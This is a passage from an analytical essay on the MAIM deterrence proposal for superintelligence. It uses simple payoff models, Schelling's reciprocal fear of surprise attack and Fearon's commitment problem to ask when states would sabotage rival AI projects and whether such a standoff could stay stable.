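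Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined racer toward safer methods. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to influence a race, but in making it they concede that the race may go on. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage would therefore give a government that had decided to race a reason to hurry.

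### Sabotage that only delays

In the inequality, sabotage either stops the project for good or does nothing. MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, because an attacker would struggle to reach chips spread across many sites and owners. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argued that a single attack would not harm a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

The growth of the chip supply supports them. Suppose a country's computing power is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate at which world sales have been rising, and an attacker destroys 90% of it without harming the chip factories. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, the country would be back to its old total in about eight months. A year after that, it would be less than three months behind where it would have been without the attack. Its largest projects might suffer more, because new chips don't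 come with buildings and power, but the damage would shrink quickly as the new supply grew much larger than the loss.

A racer that expects only delay is hard to put off. Suppose each successful act of sabotage costs it two years, each year of delay reduces the value of success by 10%, and each recovery costs another 10:

| Successful attacks | Value of eventual success | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
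| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 81 | 20 | 61 |
| 2 | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 53 | 40 | 13 |
| 4 | 43 | 50 | −7 |

Giving up would be the racer's better choice only if it expected at least four successful attacks. A single long delay could also be enough to make it give up if another country would finish first in the meantime, but MAIM is meant to stop that country too.

Hendrycks and Khoja only want MAIM to gain time, and by that standard a two-year delay succeeds if governments use it to reach an agreement. But those governments would have to negotiate during a campaign of sabotage, and Iran let inspectors see less after each round of attacks.

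Nobody knows whether a campaign of repeated sabotage could be sustained. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this kind of standoff the "Threat of Sabotage" regime, lists this as an open question. Large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, so the answer depends heavily on whether dangerous capabilities require them. The paper also warns that slow-moving governments may not develop sabotage methods in time.

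### What a rival can see

A government can't sabotage a project it has failed to notice. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to expect such failures. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to count, but a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of two American administrations in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a government to react to. The work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying on a rival's progress also helps the spy's own country catch up, so the rival has good reason to resist it.

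Arnold mainly worries that governments would make mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new kind of model that put China ahead. Analysts can reduce one error by changing how much evidence they require, but this makes the other more common.

Small error rates add up over a long standoff. If a country has a 5% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. If it requires stronger evidence and so misses one real bid in five, q can't exceed 80% even if its sabotage never fails.

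Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think governments don't need an exact red line. No rival has tested the vague American threat of a nuclear reply to a crippling cyberattack, and laws that rely on words such as "reasonable" still influence behavior. Abecassis thought an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

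The first answer is fair to MAIM, but it doesn't make denial more stable. A government deciding whether to attack must rely on the same poor information whoever is to blame for it. The second answer is stronger. Vague limits can work if both sides have a rough idea of what lies beyond them, but AI development gives them little basis for one. MIRI compares the problem to "salami slicing," in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and their share could rise to nearly all of it without any one step that everyone would recognize as the start of a recursion.

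Inspections would help most, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't convincingly threaten to sabotage dangerous projects until it can tell which ones are dangerous. To get inspections, the state might have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and its rival would probably regard that as blackmail. This objection may be too strong, since states could start with what satellites and spies already show them and then bargain for more. But the early years of the standoff, when governments know least about each other, would be the most dangerous.

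### When sabotage is worth the risk

The saboteur faces a different calculation. Let L be the loss it fears from the rival's project, c the cost of the attack, and R the expected cost of retaliation, meaning the harm multiplied by the chance that it comes. Sabotage is worthwhile if

qL > c + R

With q = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 5, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 50. Subtracting c leaves a net gain of 45, so the saboteur is deterred only if the expected harm from retaliation exceeds 45. If it thinks a reply is 30% likely, the harm from that reply would have to exceed 150.

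More reliable sabotage makes the saboteur harder to deter. The racer in the first example gives up only if q is at least 0.9, but at that level the expected loss from retaliation has to exceed 85 to deter the saboteur. If sabotage is reliable enough to deter bids for superintelligence, governments will also be more tempted to use it.

So far, the saboteur has been certain that the project is a bid for dominance. If the saboteur is unsure, it has to multiply L by the probability that the project is such a bid. The table shows how high that probability must be before sabotage is worthwhile, with L still at 100 and c at 5.

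| Expected cost of retaliation | Probability needed if sabotage works 50% of the time | Probability needed if it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 28% |
| 40 | 90% | 50% |
| 60 | Never worthwhile | 72% |
| 90 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If the target cannot retaliate, a government with reliable means of sabotage would attack even a project it thought was probably harmless. The target's inability to retaliate makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it also makes it tempting to sabotage early, on evidence far too thin to justify a war.

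The calculation compares attacking now with never attacking. A government that could attack just as effectively later should wait and learn more, as the earlier example of a rival's hardening showed. Weak retaliation leads to early attacks mainly when the saboteur thinks it will soon lose the chance to attack.

A rival can also lower L, the feared loss, through reassurance. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treats reassurance as part of deterrence because a government deciding whether to attack compares attacking with what it expects to happen if it doesn't. If the feared loss were 40 instead of 100, and sabotage worked half the time, an expected harm from retaliation of just over 15 would be enough to deter an attack. As a warning, Mueller cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was desperate. He considers it plausible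 that China's leaders might feel the same way if they were about to lose the race decisively.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Thomas Schelling described another way weak retaliation can lead to an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

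A simple example shows how a modest fear can grow. Suppose each of two governments thinks the following about the other:

- there is a 20% chance that it will attack whatever happens
- there is a 35% chance that it is nervous and will attack if it sees at least a 20% danger of being attacked
- there is a 45% chance that it is calm and will attack only if it sees a danger above 50%

Both governments see at least a 20% danger of being attacked, which is enough to make a nervous government attack. The 35% chance that the other government is nervous raises the danger to 55%, which is enough to make a calm government attack too. If that chance were 25%, the danger would rise only to 45%, and a calm government would wait.

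A secure second strike stops this process by removing the advantage of attacking first. Arnold thinks MAIM could set off a similar spiral. Each country would reason that its rival will attack if the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it should attack first. Mazarr quotes Rehman and his colleagues, who feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The spiral is probably weaker for sabotage than for nuclear weapons, because sabotage usually leaves the victim able to retaliate. The exceptions are when the victim's cyber units depend on the disabled AI systems, and when the race is so close that the attacker might finish before the victim could respond. In either case, striking first would bring the kind of advantage Schelling worried about.

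### When power is about to shift

A government may also attack a rival even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack first. In a 1995 article, James Fearon explained why a state that is losing power may start a war even though both sides would prefer a deal. The rising state can't bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. A promise of an equal split would suit both states, since the rising state would get only 40 − 10 = 30 from a war this year. But next year the rising state could get 80 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 30. The declining state therefore attacks now, because it expects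 50 from fighting and at most 30 from waiting.

In this example, war comes because the shift in the chance of winning (40 points) is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war (20 points). Robert Powell, another political scientist, later emphasized the speed of the shift. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for the other's decline each year with a new concession. If it shifts suddenly, the rising state may be unable to concede enough in time.

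Superintelligence might produce a very large and sudden shift in power. *Against racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible if a country can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. Inspectors could confirm that the country was keeping its promises today, but not that it would keep them after it had built AGI. Sabotage has the same motive as preventive war, but it aims to prevent the shift rather than to settle who gets what, so a successful attack might not lead to a full war.

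Fearon himself expects a much smaller shift. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a nuclear-armed state could answer threats over vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war, so AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce such a state. If governments agree with him, L is modest and sabotage rarely makes sense. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would also weaken the case for sabotage because governments would have time to adjust their bargains.

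The leader might also have a reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. The first state to get AGI could try to keep its monopoly by disabling every other program. Weak retaliation would then make the leader safer and leave the other programs exposed.

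These cases also make it harder to call MAIM preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. Mueller defines preemption as striking before an adversary does, and prevention as fighting sooner instead of later. He notes that preemptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually isn't. By his definition, sabotaging a project that might threaten a country in two years would be preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that an intelligence recursion is an imminent threat, but that argument applies only to very late attacks, which are the least certain to work.

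### When denial could be stable alone

Denial could work without a guaranteed reply if sabotage were very reliable and repeatable, if states could see each other's projects clearly, and if nobody gained by moving first. Measures that help meet one of these conditions can make another harder to meet.

Reliability is the requirement furthest from being met, because nobody has shown that sabotage can stop a large AI program permanently. Even if sabotage worked 90% of the time, a persistent racer would have about a 27% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Sabotage would also become harder to repeat as the target fixed the flaws that earlier attacks had used.

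Better observation would improve reliability and reduce false alarms. MIRI suggests watching for much earlier signs, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This would give a state more time to respond, and both are easier to detect than an algorithm. But MIRI accepts that responding this early would delay some of advanced AI's other benefits. It would also revive Rehman's objection in full, since a state that has to give up its most advanced chips keeps much less by complying.

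Countries could probably come closest to meeting the last condition while both were years from superintelligence. A government that can still attack next year has little reason to rush. This would stop being true near the end of a close race. Clear observation could then make matters worse, because a rival would see exactly how little time it had left.

In the expert edition of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM could prevent escalation "if carefully maintained", so they don't claim that the standoff would stay stable without effort. They also deny that they are calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to verification agreements that neither side would accept without some pressure. This is possible, but the two sides would have to reach those agreements before the conditions for denial broke down.

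### What a guaranteed reply would add or spoil

A guaranteed reply of moderate size could make denial safer. Suppose sabotage works 90% of the time and brings an expected loss of 60 from retaliation. By the earlier table, a rival would attack only if it was at least 72% sure that the project was a bid for dominance, compared with 6% without a reply. Ordinary programs would be fairly safe, though a real bid for dominance would still be in danger.

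If a saboteur's expected loss rose above 85, nobody would sabotage even an obvious bid, and MAIM would fail. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because stronger retaliation against a first strike protects both sides without shielding any act they want to prevent.

Governments could not easily keep the reply within the useful range. An expected harm of 40 would be enough to deter a saboteur that feared a loss of only 50. A reply of 60 would therefore fully protect a real bid from that country but leave it open to attack by one that feared a loss of 100. The reply also has to hit something the saboteur values enough, since a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen," as Mueller puts it.

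A guaranteed reply to sabotage would not make superintelligence less attractive to the racer either. Rivals would have to punish the bid itself to reduce the need for near-perfect sabotage. If racing always brought a penalty of 40 on top of the cost of 10, sabotage would have to work only 50% of the time. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need this kind of broader punishment, and warns that such punishment carries a much greater risk of escalation.

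The most useful reply would depend on what the saboteur had attacked. Governments could promise to retaliate for sabotage of a project that had accepted inspections, and to tolerate sabotage of one that had crossed an agreed line. Other countries could support this by joining in sanctions only in the first case. But the victim would still decide whether to use its own weapons. A government that had just lost its bid for superintelligence would be unlikely to accept that the sabotage was justified, so a saboteur would have to plan for retaliation whatever the agreement said.
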